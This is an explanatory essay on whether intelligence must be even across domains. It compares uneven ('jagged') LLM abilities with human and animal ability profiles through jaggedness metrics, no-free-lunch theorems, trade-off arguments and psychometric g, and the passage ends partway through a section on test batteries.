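# Must intelligence be even across domains? Humans, animals and machines compared

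## The claim, its rivals and what "even" means

AI researchers use "jaggedness" to mean large differences between one system's scores in different domains. A domain is a group of tasks that draw on similar knowledge or skill, such as arithmetic, navigation or reading other minds. The standard example of a jagged system is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text and that developers usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Andrej Karpathy (2026), an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, gave a now typical contrast in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, posted in April 2026. A leading model can restructure a program of 100,000 lines or find security flaws that nobody knew about, yet it may advise someone who wants to wash a car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. Karpathy's earlier favourite example was the number of letters in "strawberry",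 which models got wrong until developers patched the fault, and developers may fix the car wash error too.

The strengths are easier to document. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, lists gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology.

The observation is older than LLMs. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces it to Hans Moravec, who found in 1988 that high-level reasoning took little computation compared with low-level perception. Calling it "jagged" is more recent. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the word to a 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues, who wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" between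 tasks that AI does easily and tasks that seem similarly difficult but that it cannot do. Karpathy began to write of "jagged intelligence" in July 2024. When Mollick pointed him to the 2023 paper, Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

### Three claims

A common reaction to the car-wash answer is that anything that gives it can't be intelligent, since no person able to restructure a large program would give it. One reply, referred to here as the no-law claim, is that the reaction assumes a law nobody has established. On this view, no general law requires intelligence to be even across domains, since people and animals are uneven, and machines are uneven in places that look odd to people.

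The claim that intelligence need not be even across domains denies a universal statement, so one mind that is clearly intelligent and clearly uneven is enough to prove it. For the same reason, we can predict very little from it. It would be true even if almost every mind were nearly even and only a handful were not. To conclude that we should expect uneven machines, we need further premises about how often minds are uneven and by how much.

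The claim has a stronger rival on either side. One is the rising-together claim, that whatever makes a mind better in one domain makes it better in most others. Psychologists have a related idea in g, the general factor that summarises what positively correlated tests have in common. AI developers treat the claim more as a bet on training. In a March 2026 episode of the podcast No Priors, *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch and the Loopy Era of AI*, the host Sarah Guo described some research groups' premise that a model that gets smarter at code should get better at everything. Karpathy doubted it: "Maybe we're seeing a little bit of that, but not a satisfying amount."

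As evidence, Karpathy reported that models asked for a joke still say that scientists don't trust atoms because they make everything up, just as they did three or four years earlier, although newer models can work for hours on a programming task. He attributed this to laboratories improving models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check, and not optimising for jokes. In the Sequoia talk, he similarly attributed the large improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the large amount of chess that, as he understood it, OpenAI had added to the training data, though some people took the improvement for general progress. One joke is weak evidence against a claim about most domains, and Karpathy did allow that some improvement spreads between them. The chess example is more useful because it shows how two domains can improve together when a developer adds training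 data for both, without progress in one helping the other.

The trade-off claim is the opposite, that being good at one thing makes a mind bad at others. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby called this principle the iron law of intelligence. Karpathy described a milder idea on the same podcast, and the two are easily confused. He expected AI models to split into something like species, much as some animals have an overdeveloped visual cortex or another enlarged brain part that suits their niche. But the specialised models he had in mind would keep a competent core and gain mainly in speed and efficiency, so the reason to specialise is cost. He also admitted that he had not seen much of this yet. He came closer to describing a real trade-off when he said that developers have not fully worked out how to fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower set of tasks) without it losing capabilities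 it already had.

The three claims imply different interpretations of the car wash failure. If competence rises together, failing at something so easy is evidence that the strength in programming is shallower than it looks. If there is a trade-off, some such failure comes with the strength. If there is no law, the failure alone supports neither conclusion. Across many minds, the rising-together claim predicts positive correlations between domains and the trade-off claim predicts negative ones, while the no-law claim is compatible with either. The claims are not strictly exclusive, since a larger brain or a longer training run might improve every domain while the domains still compete for shares of a fixed budget.

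### Karpathy on people and machines

The reply that appeals to human unevenness depends on a premise about humans, and people who know the machines well disagree about that premise. Karpathy himself has taken different positions on it.

Karpathy's 2024 post *Jagged Intelligence* collected failures of that summer's models. They got wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger and made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, and ChatGPT-4o counted only two letters "r" in "barrier". Models that could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers could not tell whether two circles overlapped. In people, he wrote, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood". On this account, unevenness distinguishes machines from humans. He did not think it was permanent, and expected developers to address it by improving how they train models,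 not just by making them bigger.

By the end of the following year his view had shifted. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, reproduced a picture with human intelligence in blue and AI in red, and wrote in the caption that he liked this version "for pointing out that human intelligence is also jagged in its own different way". He attributed the difference to what each is optimised for. Human brains, he wrote, are optimised for the survival of a tribe in the jungle, whereas LLMs are optimised for imitating human text, collecting rewards in mathematical puzzles and winning users' votes.

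The podcast of March 2026 has both positions within a few minutes. Talking to a coding agent, Karpathy said, felt like talking to a brilliant doctoral student and a ten-year-old at once, a combination one would not meet in a person because people are "a lot more coupled" and have "a lot less" jaggedness. Guo objected that a person can be very good at mathematics and still tell a really bad joke. "Yeah, that's true," he answered, and went back to his complaint that gains in some domains were not reaching all the others. (The phrase "not smooth human minds", which appears in the Sequoia write-up of the next month, is poor evidence of what he thinks: it stands in a summary that he had an LLM write.)

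These three remarks could all be true at once, because they are about different things. The first is about correlation and growth, the caption is about the pattern of one kind of mind, and the podcast remark is about how uneven people are compared with machines.

### Two meanings of "even"

An ability profile is the set of scores that one person, animal or system gets across several domains. Its level is the average score, and its shape is the pattern of high and low scores around that average. Calling human intelligence even can mean that scores correlate across a population, so that people who are good at one thing tend to be good at another. It can also mean that the scores in one person's profile lie close together.

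Three invented people show how much the two can differ. Suppose an examiner marks three tests from 0 to 100, where 100 is the best performance any human or machine has ever achieved.

| | Mental arithmetic | Finding a route | Recognising faces | Average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 50 | 85 | 46 | 83 |
| Ben | 4 | 60 | 90 | 51 | 86 |
| Cara | 6 | 70 | 95 | 57 | 89 |

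The correlation between any two of these tests is exactly 1. Whoever is better at arithmetic is also better at routes and faces, in strict proportion, so ability is perfectly even in the first meaning. Yet the three people, who differ in level, all have profiles of the same uneven shape, running from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. A psychologist who tested only these people could report a perfect general factor and would have no reason to notice that all of them are very bad at arithmetic compared with a pocket calculator.

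The profiles change if the examiner measures people against each other instead of against an outside standard. The usual tool is the z-score, the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the average of a reference group. With these three as the reference group, Ana scores −1.22 on every test, Ben 0 and Cara +1.22. All three profiles are now perfectly flat, although the people have not changed.

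This holds beyond the invented case. Take N tests, turn every score into a z-score on the population's own norms, and let r̄ be the average correlation over all pairs of tests. For each person, compute the variance of their N z-scores around their own mean. Averaged over the population, that variance is

(1 − 1/N) × (1 − r̄).

Each z-score has variance 1 by construction, and the variance of people's mean scores is 1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r̄. Subtracting the second from the first gives the average variance within a person. With r̄ = 1 this is zero, as in the table. With ten tests and an average correlation of 0.5 it is 0.45, which corresponds to a typical spread of about two-thirds of a standard deviation within one person. The two meanings of "even" are therefore linked when a population's scores are standardized against that same population, because high correlations then limit how uneven its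 members can be. The link does not hold on any other scale, so Karpathy's 2024 remark and his 2025 caption can both be right.

### The baseline and the jaggedness index

Raw scores cannot show whether a profile is flat, because seven points on an arithmetic test and seven on a face recognition test have no common unit. Comparing them requires a baseline, which is a reference group whose average and spread are used to put raw scores on a common scale. Karpathy's 2024 post used humans as the baseline, saying that some things work extremely well "by human standards" while others fail catastrophically, "again by human standards".

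Morris and colleagues turned this into a formula. For each task i, take the system's score xᵢ, subtract the human average μᵢ and divide by the human standard deviation σᵢ. Then clip the result at a limit C, for instance 3, so that no single task counts for more than C in either direction:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)).

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped z-scores over the N tasks, with z̄′ as their mean:

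J = √[(1/N) × Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)²].

The index runs from 0 to C. A system that is better than people by the same margin on every task gets 0, and so does one that is uniformly worse, because the index measures only how unevenly a system performs relative to people. The average z-score can measure its overall level, though when Morris and colleagues discuss progress towards general AI, they look instead at the floor, the general capability above which the peaks rise. They contribute a method, which they worked through for two Gemini models on two tests, and leave the measurement of real systems to later research.

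A machine that scores 60 on each of the three tests has a flat profile on the outside yardstick. On the norms of Ana, Ben and Cara, its z-scores are about +34 for arithmetic, 0 for routes and −7 for faces. These clip to +3, 0 and −3, which gives a J of 2.45 out of a possible 3, while the three people each get 0. So the machine is even and the people are jagged on the outside yardstick, but the opposite is true on the human norms. The outside yardstick isn't neutral either, because it depends on which solver holds the record in each test.

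Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept" and grant that people are jagged too, in the sense that nobody is equally good at everything. They therefore use the average of many people as the baseline. This average has its own peaks and valleys, as they note, and a model with the same ones counts as smooth. The baseline is sensible for their purpose, because they are concerned with the risks of systems that fail where a user expects competence. But it can't settle whether minds in general are even, because it makes the average human profile flat by definition. A fairer comparison would set a machine's J beside the J of individual people, though measuring both against human norms would still favour the people. By the formula above, the typical person's J on those norms must be below 1 as long as human abilities do not correlate negatively on average, while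 a machine's J has no such limit.

The number also depends on several other choices. One is the human spread in the denominator, which matters a great deal for tasks that nearly everyone can do. If 98 per cent of adults would answer a question correctly, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong score is 0.14, and a model that gets it wrong lands seven standard deviations below average. If only half of adults would answer correctly, the same mistake would put the model one standard deviation below. The car-wash answer is presumably so striking partly because people hardly vary on that question.

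Clipping limits such extremes and prevents an infinite value where no human can do the task, but it hides differences above the ceiling. A system with raw z-scores of 4, 40 and 400 would get a J of 0 with C at 3. Morris and colleagues concede that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile (the 99.9th corresponds to a z-score of 3.1) or using a measure based on medians. The result also depends on the reference group. Their worked example compares a model with the expert average in mathematics but with the ordinary human average in visual reasoning. Using the ordinary adult average for both would presumably raise the mathematics score and widen the gap. The scheme also has people and models work without the calculators and search engines they normally have.

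How even an intelligence looks also depends on the list of tasks. Frameworks from cognitive psychology list about ten to twenty broad abilities, while catalogues of occupational skills range from 232 work activities to about 14,000 skills. Broad categories average out strengths and weaknesses that finer ones would show.

Some of the unevenness that bothers users is too fine-grained for any of these lists to capture. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) concedes that humans are imperfect too, but argues that AI's faults are new in being "local" and "opaque". A model answers one prompt correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) adds that performance varies with the size of the model, the computing power it uses and the way a user specifies the task, and that accuracy collapses once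 a problem passes a certain complexity. It describes the systematic study of these variations as being at an early stage. A person and a model could have identical domain scores and still differ in this finer unevenness. To test for that, an experimenter would have to give both of them the same problem in slightly different forms.

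## Theoretical arguments for and against a law

The no-law claim would be false if a theorem or general principle forced minds to be either even or uneven. Those who argue for unevenness usually cite the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about learning algorithms. Several writers also appeal to limited resources, a separate argument that they often conflate with the theorem. The main argument for evenness is that many domains share structure, so a mind that learns the structure gets better at all of them.

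### The no-free-lunch theorem

A learning algorithm uses examples to predict the outputs for inputs it hasn't seen. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that no algorithm does this best if we assume nothing about the rule that connects inputs to outputs and score each prediction as right or wrong. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, each beats the other on equally many possible rules. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search, in which an algorithm tries one point after another to find the best one.

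In symbols, let f range over all functions from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs, and let E(Φ | f, m, A) be the expected performance of search algorithm A on f after m trials. The sum

Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, A)

is the same for every A. So if A does better than its rivals on some set of functions, it does worse on the rest by the same total amount.

A reader can check the learning version by hand with three inputs, each labelled yes or no. The learner sees the first two labels and predicts the third.

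| Labels of inputs 1, 2 and 3 | "Repeat the last label" | "Switch from the last label" |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | right | wrong |
| yes, yes, no | wrong | right |
| yes, no, yes | wrong | right |
| yes, no, no | right | wrong |
| no, yes, yes | right | wrong |
| no, yes, no | wrong | right |
| no, no, yes | wrong | right |
| no, no, no | right | wrong |

Both rules predict the third label correctly for four of the eight functions, and so does every other rule. Whatever two labels the learner has seen, exactly two functions fit them. Those two differ only in the third label, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. There are four possible pairs of labels, so every rule is right for four functions.

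If the two constant functions (all yes and all no) instead share half the total probability equally, and the other six share the rest equally, each constant function has probability 1/4 and each of the others 1/12. After yes and yes, only yes-yes-yes and yes-yes-no remain possible. The first is three times as probable as the second, so predicting a third yes is right 75 per cent of the time. After two different labels, yes and no are still equally probable. Over all cases, repeating the last label is right two-thirds of the time and switching one-third.

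The theorem implies a kind of law of unevenness. A learner that predicts better than chance for some of the eight functions must do worse than chance for others, and only a learner that tosses a coin does equally well on all eight. But this law covers all possible functions, most of which nobody will ever meet. If each input is a combination of ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, a number with 309 digits, and nearly all of these functions are lists of labels without any pattern. Domains such as arithmetic, navigation and reading other minds are a tiny selection from such a space, and the theorem allows a learner to be even or uneven across them. If all three came from the world that favours constant functions, the repeating rule would do equally well in all three, and better than chance, because the functions on which it does badly would rarely occur. If one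 of them came from a world that favours switching, the same rule would do badly there.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats weighting all functions equally as a tool for proving things, not a description of the world. He argues that the theorem still matters in a structured world, because structure alone doesn't determine which algorithm to use. If yes-yes-no and no-no-yes were the favoured functions, the world would be just as structured as before, but "the same again" would be right only 25 per cent of the time after two equal labels. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the probabilities of the problems it meets. Wolpert also discusses cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever method did best on held-out data. Choosing the method that did worst does better than this on as many possible problems as it does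 worse. Hardly any scientist would do that, so nearly all of them must be relying on some assumption about the world, which Wolpert says nobody has formalised.

The exact result also depends on conditions that real problems may not meet. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that when the functions in a finite set are equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally well on average only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a function's values among its inputs always gives another function in the set. A set of smooth, hill-shaped functions isn't closed, because shuffling turns a hill into noise, and Igel and Toussaint think that the problem classes of practical interest are unlikely to be closed either. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) reports that no such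 theorems hold outside a few extreme cases. The scoring rule matters too, as Wolpert pointed out in his early work. If the labels are 0 and 1 and the penalty is the squared error, a learner that always answers 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 each time, while one that answers only 0 or 1 has an average penalty of 0.5.

### The iron law and limited resources

In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) stated the trade-off claim bluntly, without citing a theorem: "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He was arguing against the intuition that intelligence is a single substance that beings have more or less of. He inferred that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence to discover, and that adding enough transistors won't by itself produce intelligence.

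If "others" means other possible functions, the law follows from the no free lunch theorem, at least for right-or-wrong scores. For example, a program that always repeats the last label is intelligent about constant functions but stupid about a function whose labels run yes, yes, no. But on this reading, the law doesn't show that a good mathematician must be a bad navigator, because the theorem doesn't establish that the functions on which a program fails include tasks that actually come up.

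The law is also limited to single programs, whereas minds run many. Suppose a coloured light indicates which of two worlds the learner is in. Constant functions are more likely under a red light, and yes-yes-no and no-no-yes are more likely under a blue one. After two equal labels, a learner that can only repeat the label is right 75 per cent of the time under red and 25 per cent under blue. A learner that can also predict the opposite label, and uses the light to choose between the two rules, is right 75 per cent of the time under both. No theorem rules this out, because the colour is just another input. The second learner needs memory for another rule and a way of knowing when to apply it.

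Tooby makes much the same argument about brains. He argues that evolution built intelligence by bundling "idiot savants", each gifted in its own domain, and that as the bundle grows, the range of problems it handles badly shrinks but never disappears. The architecture has to match these specialised programs to problems, translate between their data formats, and set priorities among them. He recalls being halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, where his terror of falling conflicted with the need to climb to safety. He also notes that brains are tiny compared with the universe, so evolution favoured small shortcuts that discard nearly all the available information.

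The law applies to real minds only with these premises about limited resources and how evolution works. They make it plausible that every mind has gaps, but they don't imply that strength in one domain comes with weakness in another. By Tooby's account, an animal with more programs could be good at more things, so abilities in different domains could well be positively correlated across such animals.

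The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) presented the resource argument as an engineering rule in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium. He wrote that nobody can optimise every dimension of a design and that "you can only have tradeoffs." A mind like a Swiss army knife would do many things passably but none of them very well. He thinks people exempt minds from this rule because they believe their own are general-purpose. In his view, human intelligence is a very specific type that evolved to keep one species alive.

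*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives a good counterexample from baseball. Running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting are separate skills, yet every major-league center fielder is far better than the author at all of them. Trade-offs within fixed resources don't rule this out, since one mind may have more resources than another or use them more efficiently.

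Even when total resources are fixed, how much specialisation is best depends on which combinations of abilities those resources can produce. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, describes hypothetical minds with social, spatial and scientific intelligence scored from 0 to 100, and takes a mind's power to be the product of the three scores. Suppose that minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take the same resources to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the specialist is the most powerful even though multiplying the scores favours balance. If the same resources could build a (20, 20, 20) mind, its power would be 8,000. The post presents its resource requirements as a possibility, and nobody in the discussion below it had measured any.

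### A theorem about training budgets

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (May 2026), a purely theoretical preprint, Shu and Wei tried to make the budget argument precise for machine learning. They consider gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network. Each step t computes the gradient g_t, which points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, and moves the network's parameters in the opposite direction by η_t times the gradient's length.

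Each capability i is a function of the parameters. Shu and Wei define its "energy share" E_i(t) as the fraction of step t's immediate effect on all the capabilities that falls on capability i, so the shares add up to 1 by definition. The budget B is the total length of all the steps, Σ η_t‖g_t‖. Capability i's part of it is W_i = Σ η_t‖g_t‖E_i(t), so the parts add up to B.

The theorem rests on three assumptions. The capabilities vary smoothly with the parameters. No step makes any of the capabilities under study worse, to a first approximation. And the improvement in a capability per unit of its part of the budget always lies between two positive constants, α and β. Writing G_i for the total gain in capability i, and leaving out error terms that shrink with the size of the steps, Shu and Wei derive

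G_i ≥ αW_i for each capability, and Σ G_i ≤ βB.

If one capability takes a larger share of a fixed budget, less remains for the others, and the theorem guarantees them a smaller gain.

This is weaker than it sounds, because a lower guaranteed gain need not mean a lower actual gain. Suppose two capabilities share a budget of 10, and each unit of budget yields between α = 1 and β = 2 units of improvement. An even split guarantees each capability a gain of at least 5. A split of 7 to 3 guarantees the second capability only 3, but it may gain as much as 6. If the even split yields 1 unit of improvement per unit of budget and the uneven split yields 2, the even split gives gains of 5 and 5, while the uneven split gives 14 and 6. Both capabilities then gain more under the uneven split.

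Whether that can happen depends on how much a single step helps several capabilities at once. The energy shares don't show this, because a step that improves ten capabilities equally counts as a tenth for each, even when none of them would have gained more on its own. Shu and Wei acknowledge the exception by stating that their trade-off holds "absent higher-order synergy terms". They also add a measure of coupling, the cosine of the angle between the directions in which two capabilities improve. Training aimed at one capability helps the other when the cosine is positive and harms it when the cosine is negative.

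The assumption that no capability gets worse also means that the theorem can't support Tooby's "stupid". Neglected capabilities may improve more slowly than they could have, but they don't decline. A fixed budget can also be split evenly, so to predict jagged models we would need a reason to expect training to split it unevenly. Whether it does depends on the training objective and the data.

### All computable environments

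The case for general learners goes back to a definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, quote it in order to criticise it: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The range is every environment that a computer program could generate. Legg and Hutter's formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

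Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where V(π, μ) is the reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

The weights matter because they introduce structure. Giving half the probability to the constant functions was a crude version of this weighting, since "always yes" is a very short description. Wolpert discusses attempts to refute no free lunch with such weights, and objects only that they assume a particular set of probabilities. He agrees that some algorithms are better than others given those probabilities. An agent good at finding short descriptions should then do well in any domain that has one, such as planetary motion or grammar. This is the best theoretical reason to expect competence in different domains to rise together.

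Υ does not require evenness, because it is a weighted average, and an agent with large strengths and large gaps can get the same score as one with neither. The definition also leaves out how much computation an agent needs. The ideal agent for this measure, which Hutter called AIXI, is not computable, so any real system can only approximate it, and the approximation may be much better in some domains than in others.

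*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues that people would score very low on such a scale, and so are not general in this sense at all, because we would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen computer program will do. But the formula gives complicated programs the least weight. A commenter on the post objected that nothing with limited computing power can predict random programs, so our failure to do so doesn't show that we are specialised. The commenter also asked why, if specialists are so much better, people learned chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any specialised mind for them. The post's author replied that most animal intelligence is extremely specialised, and that minimal understanding and planning may achieve a lot.

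### LeCun, Hassabis and "general"

The Decoder's report *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers a public argument in December 2025 between two prominent AI researchers about whether people are general intelligences. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks people are highly specialised and their apparent generality is an illusion. For example, he said people are bad at chess, and computers much better, because people don't have enough memory to search broadly through the tree of possible moves.

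Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the no-free-lunch point that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. But he argued that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and today's large AI models are both approximately general in this sense. On chess, he found it more remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented the game at all.

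Hassabis's claim depends heavily on the qualifier "in theory", because it appeals to the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Kelly had already objected to such arguments in 2017, arguing that no real computer has unlimited memory or time, and that two systems equivalent in principle can differ enormously in what they manage in real time. Running a program is also different from learning it. An ordinary desktop computer can run any program that fits in its memory, but that doesn't make it able to find the right program from examples.

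LeCun's side of the argument has a different weakness. In their paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues answer Hassabis directly. They write that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, our finite memory, time and attention let us handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". That is surely true, but it is true of every finite system, so it doesn't help us judge which finite systems are more general than others. Their remark that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen isn't objectively good at chess is about the baseline, as with Ana, Ben and Cara's arithmetic.

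Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on no free lunch. They say that under the theorem, any definition of general AI that covers everything computable is infeasible. They then offer to "frame it differently", arguing that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves next to nothing for each. This is a different argument. No free lunch would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy, because the learner still couldn't infer the third label from the other two. The energy argument doesn't need the theorem, but it assumes that each task requires its own share of the energy. If one piece of learning serves a thousand tasks, the learner spends energy on it only once. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that this can happen, and that training on several tasks together can help when they share structure. Joint training can also cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete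 for space in the network or pull its parameters in conflicting directions.

Their leading example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved the prediction of protein structures through a design and training specific to that task. They expect a system that must both predict protein structures and fold laundry to do worse on proteins than the specialist, unless it contains something like a specialist. They may be right, but a generalist could do worse than a different specialist in every domain and still be equally capable across domains, so the success of specialists isn't evidence that generalists are uneven.

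Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the goal of general AI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at any task people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. I doubt that Hassabis would call such a system anything but general, so the disagreement is partly about a word. The two sides also disagree about how much of what a learner acquires in one domain carries over to the next, and neither side's theory settles that.

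### Whether there is a single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that intelligence can't be reduced to one scale without arbitrary choices. They treat it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to divide them into types or decide how much each type should count. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be an equally plausible model that gave a very different result.

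Legg and Hutter give more weight to environments that a shorter program can describe, but the objection still applies. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and even if it didn't, it is hard to see why simpler environments should matter more to us.

Building on Susan Schneider's work on "savant systems", Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. They conclude that a bizarre error on one task doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high IQ test score doesn't show that it has broad abilities.

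A good deal depends on a condition they state themselves. A single scale throws away a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". Suppose instead that the correlations are strong. Let every pair of abilities correlate at r across some population, with scores in z-score units. Model X averages k of the abilities, and Model Y averages k completely different ones. Each average has variance (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, and the covariance between them is r, so the correlation between the two models' scores is

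kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With five abilities in each model and r = 0.5, this comes to 0.83. Two people who disagreed completely about which abilities matter would still rank the population in much the same order. With r = 0.1 the figure falls to 0.36, and with r = 0 the two rankings are unrelated. So if abilities correlate well enough, the weights make little difference, even if they are as arbitrary as Chilson and Schwitzgebel say. Following the psychologist Howard Gardner, they believe that human intellectual skills correlate poorly, but the results of mental test batteries count against this.

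However, a correlation describes only the population in which it was measured. One found among people doesn't justify ranking machines on a single scale, or doubting a model's programming because of its car-wash answer. Suppose a person scores 50 in each of two domains and a machine scores 90 in one and 10 in the other. With equal weights, they tie at 50. If the machine's better domain counts for 60 per cent, the machine leads by 58 to 50, and if it counts for 40 per cent, the machine trails by 42 to 50. Even a strong correlation between the two abilities among people doesn't determine which weights to use here.

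## Human test batteries: correlated abilities and uneven individuals

The best evidence for the claim that abilities rise together comes from people. Someone who does better than average on a vocabulary test will probably also do better than average at mental arithmetic, at finding the rule in a row of shapes and at remembering a list of words. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations across individuals the positive manifold. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g and Correlations* counts it among the best-established and most replicated findings in psychology, and it holds even for tests that seem to measure quite different abilities. But the correlations are moderate, so a person can still be considerably better at some tests than at others.

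### Spearman's finding

The English psychologist Charles Spearman gave the first systematic account of the pattern in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He tested 123 people, most of them pupils at a village school in Berkshire or at a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow. He tested the 24 oldest village children one at a time. For pitch, brightness and weight, he looked for the smallest difference that the child could judge correctly about eight times in ten.

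Spearman then compared these thresholds with several estimates of intelligence. One was a boy's place in the school's examination order. Another corrected that place for age. A boy who was 20th in the examinations and 22nd in age had done two places better than his age predicted, so he ranked just above a boy who was 15th in the examinations and 16th in age, who had done one place better.

Judging pitch and learning Latin have little obvious connection, so a correlation between them is more surprising than one between two school subjects. Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share one fundamental function, which he called g, and that each also has an element specific to it. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he had trouble defining g but thought it reflected a kind of "mental energy".

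Spearman's conclusion relied partly on a correction for measurement error. Unreliable tests make a correlation look smaller than it is, so he divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If both tests have a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.5. The result estimates how closely the abilities would correlate if measured perfectly. Some of his measurements were far from perfect. In one session at the preparatory school, the boys passed the weights and cards around the room, and he noticed that some were zealous while others plainly didn't care. He thought the session mainly showed how much goodwill matters.

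### How to extract a general factor

Factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work, is a method for explaining a table of correlations with a small number of unobserved quantities. Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, and their scores correlate as follows.

| | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Puzzles | | | 0.24 |

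If a single factor produces all six correlations in the table, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their "loadings", which are their correlations with that factor. The square of vocabulary's loading is then the product of its correlations with arithmetic and puzzles, divided by the correlation between those two. This is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so vocabulary's loading is 0.8. The other loadings are 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.4 for pitch. Because six correlations are explained by only four loadings, the single-factor account can be checked. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and the product of the two pairs' correlations is 0.1344 each time. Spearman and his followers took this pattern as the sign of a single common factor.

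Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in people's scores that is associated with the factor. Here the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 16 per cent, averaging 41 per cent. The remaining 59 per cent is specific to each test or is measurement error.

Real tables rarely fit a single factor this well. Two verbal tests usually correlate more closely than their loadings on g would imply, so psychologists add group factors for verbal ability, visual ability and so on. These group factors also correlate with one another, which puts g at the top of a hierarchy. John Carroll's *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) reanalysed hundreds of earlier data sets and arranged abilities in three layers, with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and a general factor at the top.

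In modern batteries, g typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a given test. The figure depends on which tests a battery contains and how the analyst computes it. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.3, a common-factor model attributes 30 per cent of the variance to g. Principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores with the largest variance, attributes (1 + 9 × 0.3)/10, or 37 per cent, to g because its general component includes a little of the variance specific to each test.

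Test batteries are made up of tasks on which people differ, since a question that everyone answers correctly can't correlate with anything. Nearly every adult knows that a car wash requires a car, so no test of adult intelligence would ask about it. The positive manifold therefore leaves out skills that nearly everyone has.

### How much unevenness g leaves

Suppose that every pair of tests correlates at r, and write each person's z-score on test i as

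zᵢ = √r × c + √(1 − r) × sᵢ.

Here c is the person's common part, which is the same for every test, and sᵢ is a part specific to test i. The parts are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the population. Each score therefore has a variance of r + (1 − r) = 1, as a z-score should. Two different tests have only c in common, so they correlate at √r × √r = r.

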